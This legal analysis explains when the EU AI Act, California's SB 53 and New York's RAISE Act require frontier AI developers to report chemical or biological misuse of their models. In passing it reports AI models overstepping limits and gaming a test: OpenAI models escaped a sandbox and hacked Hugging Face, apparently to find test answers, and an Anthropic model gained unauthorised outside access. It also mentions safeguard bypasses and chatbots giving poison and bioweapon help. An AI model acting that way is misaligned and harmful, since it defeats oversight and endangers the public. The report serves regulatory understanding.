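# Reporting AI-assisted chemical and biological misuse to regulators in the European Union, California and New York

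## The three reporting laws and the harm they address

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI model has played a part in serious harm. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require developers of the most capable models to make these reports. The European and Californian requirements already apply, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The laws cover many kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, but this report covers only chemical or biological misuse events, in which someone uses, or tries to use, an AI model to make, obtain or release a harmful chemical or biological agent.

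A man in Charlotte has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, according to The Z92.3's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). Police have investigated. If police told a developer that a suspected poisoner had consulted its chatbot, would the developer have to report this, to whom, and by when?

One victim can be enough to require a report in the EU, while California and New York generally require a report on misuse only when it endangers more than fifty people or over $1 billion worth of property. After a call from the police about a case of misuse, a company could therefore have to report to EU regulators but not to either state.

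### What the models are and what help they could give

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, has general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are familiar examples. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. California and New York set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Models are presumed to belong to this category above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California and New York threshold.

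California and New York both describe the help they are concerned about as "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" is the most important part of the phrase. A search engine can lead a malicious person to published facts about dangerous agents, but that person still has to judge which sources are right and how they fit together. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model differs because it can pull scattered information together and guide a user through it, which used to take an expert.

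The committee cited two experiments. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students bypassed chatbots' safeguards within an hour and obtained candidate agents and practical guidance. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system, which then generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. Neither result shows that a novice could build a chemical or biological weapon, and the committee itself wrote that untrained people could do so "at least in theory". The drug-design system was a specialised tool rather than a general-purpose model, so none of the three laws would have covered it.

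More recent accounts concern products that anyone can use. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and deploy biological weapons and poisons, and that the chatbot had given detailed, workable answers. CybersecAsia's editors asked whether OpenAI should have told the police about those users. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts tested public chatbots and got strikingly detailed suggestions. These accounts are good evidence that models have given the help, but much weaker evidence about how many of the people asking could have acted on it, or meant to. A developer with only the chat logs will often be unable to tell which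 users could or did intend to act.

### Why governments want the reports

Other industries have long reported accidents to government. In the United States, aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, and suspected side effects of vaccines go to a database that two health agencies run jointly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew on those systems to work out what a reporting system for AI would need. Anyone designing such a system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who receives it, and the three AI laws differ on all four points.

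Early warning is the broadest purpose of reporting. Regulators can define a reportable event by the damage done, so they don't have to predict every way a model might cause it. One company's report may also expose a weakness in its competitors' products because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, a technique that defeats one model's safeguards can often defeat another's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, calls timely reporting essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

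If a plotter is still at large, police can act but an AI regulator mostly cannot, so emergency reports need a different recipient. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that if a developer detected its model's role in developing a bioweapon, law enforcement could respond more swiftly and effectively than the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the state's ordinary reports. California and New York therefore impose a separate, faster duty to warn an appropriate authority when an incident puts people in imminent danger.

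Reports also provide evidence for later rules. Much of the argument over AI risk still relies on laboratory tests and forecasts, and records of real incidents would give legislators firmer evidence. Cal OES must send legislators an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027. Its New York counterpart must do the same from 2028 and include any changes to the law that it recommends.

The file may be incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is compulsory. They also warn that broad criteria can produce so many trivial reports that agencies miss the important ones, and that agencies need staff to read the reports. The US government estimated that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues thought the benefits were probably larger.

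Chemical and biological misuse can also be hard to recognise, because the developer has the user's conversation with the model while the police have the evidence of a crime, and either may need the other's information to identify the incident. A developer that publishes its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, may not have the conversation, because other people can run the model on their own machines. Incentives are also a problem. Bommasani and colleagues found that reporting works best where companies and regulators share an interest in the risk. A company that fears a lawsuit over a poisoning shares that interest only in part, which is a fair argument for making reporting compulsory.

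### The EU's AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

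That provision leaves most practical matters open. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, adds detail on how signatories report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The legal duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026.

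Between those dates, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, so older copies of the Act need checking. It did not change the three articles that matter most for incident reports: Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident; Article 55; and Article 73, which governs reports on high-risk AI systems (those for certain sensitive uses or safety functions).

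The new Article 75(1a) adds an exception to Article 73 that requires providers of some high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority. The exception mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also covers systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It should have little effect before 2 December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. The exception does not change the Article 55 duty for models.

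A second amendment removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. According to the regulation's preamble, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, as it did with the Code of Practice in August 2025. Following Commitment 9 is therefore good support for a provider's claim to have met Article 55, but it does not automatically establish compliance.

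### California: from a veto to SB 53

California's law grew out of a stronger bill that failed. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down and outside audits, and would have created a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

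Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, for advice. Their working group published its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June 2025. The report endorsed no bill, but it recommended that the state start incident reporting with a tightly defined set of harms and revise the list as reports came in. It also recommended requiring developers to report incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and sharing the results with agencies that have the relevant expertise.

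Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this. It requires developers to report a short list of critical safety incidents and allows members of the public to report them too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators amended the bill to limit certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, drop a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

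Waiting for an injury before requiring a report keeps reports few and clear, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended, but it gives up some of the early warning. They note that monitoring in other industries also reveals near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its reporting duty, in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, has applied since 1 January 2026.

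### New York: California's wording with a shorter deadline

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. On 27 March 2026 she signed those changes as a chapter amendment, New York's term for a follow-up act that revises a newly signed one. The amendment, chapter 96 of 2026, replaced article 44-B of the General Business Law with a new text, effective 1 January 2027. The new text repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word.

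Copying the definitions lets a company active in both states work from one set. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonize their laws for that reason, and Hochul presented her law as building on California's. Matching definitions also make the two states less open to the Trump administration's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, which it wanted to replace with a single national law.

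New York's law does not fully match California's, however. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the reporting deadline as a marked departure, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The legislative findings stress timeliness but do not explain the choice of 72 hours. The most likely explanation is that New York's negotiators kept the 72-hour rule from the June 2025 bill. The wording of that rule was very close to that of SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom had vetoed. California's legislators chose a longer period for SB 53. The Department of Financial Services was also familiar with the interval, since it already gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report cyber incidents. It will house the new office that receives the AI reports. That office can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that SB 53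 does not give Cal OES.

| Law | Status on 6 December 2026 | Recipient of the developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | In force, with enforcement powers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53, section 22757.13 | In force | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act, article 44-B | Signed and amended; begins 1 January 2027 | The New York office, within the Department of Financial Services |

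## Which developers and models must report

A developer's duty to report depends first on how much computation it used to train its model. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the threshold in California and New York is 10^26. Meta said it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. If someone used that model to help make a chemical weapon, neither state law would require Meta to report it. The EU presumption covers the model, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply under the transition period for older models.

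### How the thresholds work

Under European Commission guidance, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider can contest the EU presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has all the duties until the Commission agrees. Citing the model's safeguards generally does not help, because the classification depends on the risks the model would present without them.

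The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. That power could matter for models like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024 that competed with the leading American ones of its day. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its provider does not have to report incidents under Article 55.

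Neither state law gives officials a similar power. California legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but they left that problem to future legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature would have to enact those updates, whereas the Commission can change the EU threshold itself.

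Under the California and New York laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company may have to report before its model is finished.

### Smaller developers have the duty but face no fine

California and New York require every frontier developer to report, whatever its revenue. Other requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward this threshold, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big company counts as large.

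The New York State Senate's bill applies the duty to report critical safety incidents to "a frontier developer" without qualification, so the duty is not limited to large developers. Summaries of the law can mislead on this, as when the law firm Davis Polk writes in its introduction that all frontier developers must report but later attributes the duty to "large developers".

In both states, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for an unreported incident only from a large frontier developer. A start-up with wealthy investors could train a model using more than 10^26 operations well before it had $500 million in sales. It would have to report an attack that met the definition, but neither law provides a fine for failing to do so. Its main reasons to comply would be its reputation and the chance that the omission came out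 later, for example in a lawsuit over the attack.

### Biological design models

Researchers train some of the AI models most relevant to biology on protein or DNA sequences. Unlike chatbots, these models predict how a sequence will behave or generate new sequences. A prominent example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its collaborators released in 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

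None of the three laws requires Evo 2's developers to report incidents. Training Evo 2 took about a fifth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and about one forty-fifth of the states' threshold. The European Commission is unlikely to bring Evo 2 under the EU rules by designating it, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 was trained with well over 10^23 operations, but it generates DNA sequences.

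That rule of thumb allows exceptions, and one could argue that predicting the effects of mutations and composing whole genomes are distinct tasks. But the Act requires "significant generality", and a model confined to DNA would fit that description poorly. The states' definition of a foundation model poses the same problem, since it requires a broad data set and "generality of output".

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data because they were concerned about misuse. The laws' thresholds still treat Evo 2 as a smaller concern than a general chatbot. That makes some sense for novices, who need a chatbot's guidance. But a trained biologist may gain more from a specialised tool, and the thresholds are a poor guide to that risk.

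If a chatbot helps someone use a specialised tool, the chatbot's developer might have to report even if the tool's developer does not. The state definitions exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

### Companies that adapt, use or give away models

Many businesses fine-tune (further train) another company's model for their own purposes. The Commission regards such a business as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU threshold for a whole model. If the original was a systemic-risk model and the business cannot find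 out or estimate its training computation, the business uses a third of 10^25 operations instead.

The Commission acknowledges that few businesses do that much fine-tuning. Those that do it to a systemic-risk model take on every duty that comes with the category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But the computation test is badly suited to chemical and biological misuse. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests removes the safeguards that matter most, yet takes a tiny fraction of a third of the model's original computation. The one-third figure is only indicative, so such a change might still qualify under the underlying standard, a significant change in systemic risk.

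The state laws are less clear on fine-tuning. The better reading is that a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations to be a frontier developer, which leaves out almost everyone who adapts another company's model. The definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computation. The ambiguity arises because a frontier model's total computation includes the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that rule could make anyone who lightly fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer.

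A business that only deploys a model does not have to report under any of these provisions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which addresses providers alone. For example, the Commission says that an employer that buys model licences for its staff does not become a provider. A company that sells a laboratory assistant built on a licensed model might notice a customer trying to make a toxin. It may be the only party that has seen the conversation, but the legal duty to report rests with the model's developer. The company could tell the developer or use the reporting channels that California and New York must open to the public. If its product counted as a high-risk system, the EU's separate rules for those systems could also apply once they take effect.

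Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can alter a copy. Publishing weights for free can still place a model on the EU market, and the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source developers do not cover models with systemic risk. The original developer of such a model therefore keeps its reporting duty, and someone who makes a small change to a copy is unlikely to become a provider.

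In California and New York, the developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". It is debatable whether a copy altered by someone else is still "its" model. Under both laws, deployment includes making a model available for modification, and catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's deployment. Legislators evidently expected other people to alter models, so a developer should assume that an attack with an altered copy can still require a report. The developer may have trouble proving which model the attacker used.

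California's law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the 10^26 threshold. New York's law has no such clause.

### Where the duties apply

The AI Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not the provider charges for it. The Commission also treats a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others in the EU, or if the use affects the rights of people there.

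New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A public chatbot that New Yorkers can use would meet that test. The test doesn't depend on where the harm occurs, so an attack in Ohio could require a report to the New York office.

SB 53 has no clause defining its territorial reach. This rarely matters for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which all have their headquarters in California. It matters more for a developer in Texas or China whose model is available to Californians. California courts generally presume that state statutes do not govern conduct that takes place wholly outside the state, but supplying a model to people in California does not meet that description. Such a developer would be unwise to assume that the missing clause exempts it. SB 53 expressly does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract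 between a developer and a federal body.

### Universities and research

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. The exemption would not extend to a company that commercialised a university's model. The law's definition of a "person" covers only individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so the law would not apply to a government agency that trained its own model. SB 53 has no academic exemption, although few universities could afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

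The AI Act has a broader research exemption, which covers models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about these exclusions. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

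These were cyberattacks, but the same legal problem would arise if an employee or outside tester misused an unreleased model to make a biological weapon. If the exemption applied, the AI Act would not require the developer to report the misuse.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was more cautious, telling Soares in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, focused on when a product reaches the market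 or enters service.

In the same Euronews report, an unnamed Commission official replied to the lawyers that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission told Soares, more broadly, that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The two positions are hard to reconcile for an incident that stays inside a laboratory. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

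The Commission could also point to its own guidance, which treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company had already released one version in the EU, an unreleased version from the same run would arguably be on the market too. This would greatly narrow the exemption, since companies often build several products from one run. This reading would not cover a model from a new run, and the guidance does not bind the courts.

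The Commission has yet to test these arguments in a formal case. In October 2026 the AI Office sent information requests to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment even if they happened during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

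OpenAI has not reported such incidents consistently. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that it had filed no formal report on an earlier incident. In May, its models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

California and New York avoid most of this argument because their rules expressly cover internal use. Their reporting forms must record whether an incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Every three months, large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can set a different schedule, but in New York this needs the office's agreement. An employee's misuse of an unreleased model could therefore require a report in either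 state if the harm met the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition is demanding, and Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* in late November that none of the agent escapes so far had clearly met it.

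## What counts as a reportable event in California and New York

A frontier developer in California or New York has to report only a "critical safety incident". Both states define the term by four alternatives, which lawyers call limbs, and any one of them is enough:

1. Someone without authorisation accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
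2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

AGORA's copy of the Californian act and the New York State Senate's bill define all four in the same words, apart from differences in style. California has "50 people" where New York has "fifty", California gives the billion dollars in figures as well as words, and New York joins the items in its lists with "or". According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Illinois defines the term identically in SB 315.

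The legislative findings that precede the definitions differ a little more. California's findings list biological attacks among the dangers, along with AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. New York's legislators kept most of that sentence but cut the examples. A court may consult findings when a law's operative words are unclear, but the omission should matter little because New York's definition of catastrophic risk lists chemical and biological weapons.

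### Why misuse usually comes under catastrophic risk

If someone uses an ordinary chatbot account to get help with a poison and a person falls ill, the provision on model weights does not apply. Even a user who tricks the model into answering a question it is meant to refuse has only typed prompts, and has neither seen nor changed the weights.

Loss of control is a poor fit too, because the model did what a person asked. Neither law defines the phrase, but in its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection classed chemical and biological attacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, in which a model acts harmfully without a human overseer's direct control. The user deceived the model in this case, but the deception category concerns a model that deceives its developer. That category might apply if the model also hid its help from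 the developer's monitoring, even if no one was injured.

Catastrophic risk is therefore the normal route for reporting misuse, with one important exception. If a thief copied a model's weights, removed the safeguards and used the model to poison one person, the limb on weights would require a report. It probably would not require one if the poisoner had used the model through an ordinary account. This limb would rarely apply to open-weight models, because their developers have authorised the public to download them. A licence that forbids removing the safeguards might make the alteration "unauthorized", but that would be a strained reading, since the limb seems aimed at intruders.

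### The elements of a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The first of these is the relevant one for chemical and biological misuse.

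Legislators left most of these terms undefined. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated that general kind of harm, even if nobody predicted the exact attack. Large frontier developers would find it hard to call a biological attack unforeseeable, because both laws require them to publish how they test for catastrophic capabilities. A developer whose tests had found no dangerous capability could argue more convincingly that the attack came as a surprise, so the risk had not been foreseeable and no catastrophic risk had materialised.

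That argument would exempt some of the incidents that governments could learn most from. Arnold and Llerena think reporting should depend on which information is most likely to change how the public or the government understands the risks, and they include unexpected events. The current definition does not use this criterion.

The developer's conduct must also "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. The contribution could be material even if the attacker brought money, equipment and some training but depended on the model for the rest. It would be too slight if the attacker already had a workable plan and used the model only to correct the plan's spelling. Most real cases would fall between these, and investigators would have to work out what the attacker could have done without the model. A chat log is only part of the evidence they would need.

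The threshold of "more than 50 people" is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Legislators did not define "serious injury", but they wrote "bodily injury" in the provisions on model weights and loss of control, so a serious injury must be something worse. A chemical release could therefore send 400 people to hospital and still fall short of the threshold if nobody died and only 45 had serious injuries.

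The alternative measure is property damage of more than $1 billion. An attack on livestock could cause that much damage without making anyone ill, and decontaminating a city district might cost as much. Medical bills and lost wages are harder to describe as property damage, and neither state counts a fall in the value of shares.

All of this harm must come from one incident. If one person attacked three places on the same morning with material from one batch, most people would call that a single incident. Neither law has a test for harder cases, such as attacks by the same person a month apart.

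The phrase "expert-level assistance" reflects advice from the governor's working group, which had told legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to what society already faced from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly committee explained that each type of conduct on the list would once have required expert knowledge. On that account, the phrase describes the quality of the help, whatever the skill of the person receiving it. Even a trained chemist can receive expert-level assistance, while a chatbot that tells a novice that a common garden plant is poisonous has not provided it.

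"Creation or release" covers making a weapon and dispersing it. Finding ingredient suppliers is part of making a weapon, so help with that should count. Help with buying a finished poison is less clearly covered, because legislators did not include acquisition. Help with choosing a victim or hiding evidence would not obviously count either.

The word "weapon" may be the biggest obstacle to treating a small case as reportable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose, so a chemical meant for murder would qualify. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Bond v. United States* (2014). A woman had used toxic chemicals to try to injure her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her under the federal statute that implements the convention. The Court held that the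 statute did not reach such a local crime, partly because people would not ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. The decision does not bind state courts interpreting state law, but a developer that did not want to report a domestic poisoning would cite it.

### Information that is already public

Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from information that a model outputs if the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful federal activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. According to the Assembly committee, the exclusion for publicly available information was one of the changes that California's legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

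Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer cannot excuse itself by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The rule is less clear when someone has posted a chatbot's answer on a website, which is not a foundation model even though the information came from one. If the posted copy counted as a public source, a developer could excuse its model's dangerous output because another model had produced it first, which is a good reason to disregard the copy.

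The hardest case is help that only gathers and explains published material. If every fact in an attacker's chat log appears somewhere in the scientific literature, the developer could argue that the information was public and that the exclusion therefore applies.

The word "form" counts against that argument, because a dozen papers that partly contradict one another are not substantially similar to one ordered explanation that resolves the contradictions and answers the reader's questions. The committee relies on much the same point when it contrasts search engines with frontier models. Much expert advice consists of selecting and explaining other people's published work, so if the exclusion covered that, little would still count as "expert-level assistance".

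The exclusion clearly covers a model that recites a textbook passage, and it probably covers one that translates or shortens a single article. Advice on what went wrong in a user's own attempt is well outside it, because nobody has published that advice. A real chat log would probably contain all of these, and neither law specifies how to treat a mixture. A sensible test would be to set aside everything the user could have found in similar form and ask whether the rest amounted to expert-level help.

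The exclusion does not affect the parts of the definition covering model weights and loss of control, because they do not mention catastrophic risk. If someone stole a model's weights and an injury resulted, the developer could not avoid reporting by showing that the thief had obtained only public information.

### How much harm is enough

Suppose an attacker, with expert-level help from a frontier model, releases a chemical or biological agent in a crowded building. The agent could have killed hundreds of people, but most of it fails to disperse, and four people are injured. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the model's developer has to report this.

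The disagreement is over the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Under a "large-harm" reading, the harm itself must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so four injuries are too few. Under a "large-risk" reading, any harm is enough if the event carried a risk of harm above either threshold.

The ordinary meaning of "materialization" favours the large-harm reading. A risk of flooding materialises when a flood happens, and the risk here is of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The neighbouring limbs also support this reading. Two of them refer to "death or bodily injury", and legislators could have used the same words here if they had wanted a single injury to suffice. The deception limb requires only behaviour that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so legislators knew how to cover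 an increase in risk without requiring the disaster itself.

Arnold and Llerena adopt this reading but do not discuss the alternative. They write that three of the four limbs require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the full threshold. The large-harm reading is also easier to apply, because counting casualties is simpler than estimating how many there might have been.

Supporters of the large-risk reading can point out that the limb sets no minimum for "harm". The figures of 50 people and $1 billion appear only in the definition of the risk. Courts also try to give every word some effect, and the words "harm resulting from" would add almost nothing if "materialization" already meant that more than 50 people were dead or seriously injured.

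The duty to give an emergency warning also supports their argument. A developer has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority once it finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. On the large-harm reading, that duty would usually arise in a misuse case only after the attack had passed the threshold. A warning could still save lives if the attack was continuing, but it would come very late for an emergency measure.

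The Assembly committee's analysis gives the large-risk reading some further support. The committee described the reporting system as a way to identify potential harms and deal with them "before escalating into catastrophes". In its example of an incident that would require an emergency warning, a model had helped to develop a bioweapon, and the committee did not say that anyone had been hurt. But the example is better evidence of what the committee hoped the law would achieve than of what its words mean. It goes further than either reading, since both require some harm under this limb, and it fits poorly with the amendments that limited some categories to actual harm.

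On balance the large-harm reading is stronger, because it gives "materialization" its normal meaning and explains why legislators set a lower level of harm in the parts on weights and loss of control. Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to mass casualties would give the government and the public little new information. That is slightly overstated for chemical and biological misuse, since officials could know that sixty people had been poisoned without knowing that an AI model had helped. But their criticism is right about the four-injury attack, which would reveal the same weakness in a model as a successful attack.

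Developers have little official guidance on this question. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to California's reporting portal, lists critical safety incidents among the things to report and refers readers to the text of the law. New York's office could settle the question for that state by regulation. Until then, a cautious developer would report the four-injury attack, but it might hesitate because it would have to explain on the reporting form why the incident qualifies, and so state that its own model had posed a catastrophic risk.

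### California's decision on the Hugging Face hack

California officials have publicly applied the definition to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and they apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

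At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the agency's deputy director for homeland security, did not answer directly. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. An agency spokesperson later gave a broader reason, telling the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

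Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, treated 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as a requirement, and Snow did not correct her. This is some evidence for the large-harm reading, but her summary was unreliable in other ways. She applied the same figures to loss of control, for which a single injury is enough. She also included a "spend threshold", although neither spending nor revenue affects a frontier developer's duty to report.

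Nobody was injured in the hack, which rules out the parts of the definition on model weights and loss of control. The part on catastrophic risk is harder to rule out, because the conduct it lists includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and Hugging Face did suffer some harm. On the large-harm reading, the hack doesn't qualify, because the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. On the large-risk reading, officials would have had to ask whether the hack could have caused that much damage. Neither Snow nor the spokesperson mentioned such an assessment, so their conclusion fits the large-harm reading better. It doesn't establish that reading, because someone who preferred the large-risk reading could also decide that the hack had never been dangerous enough.

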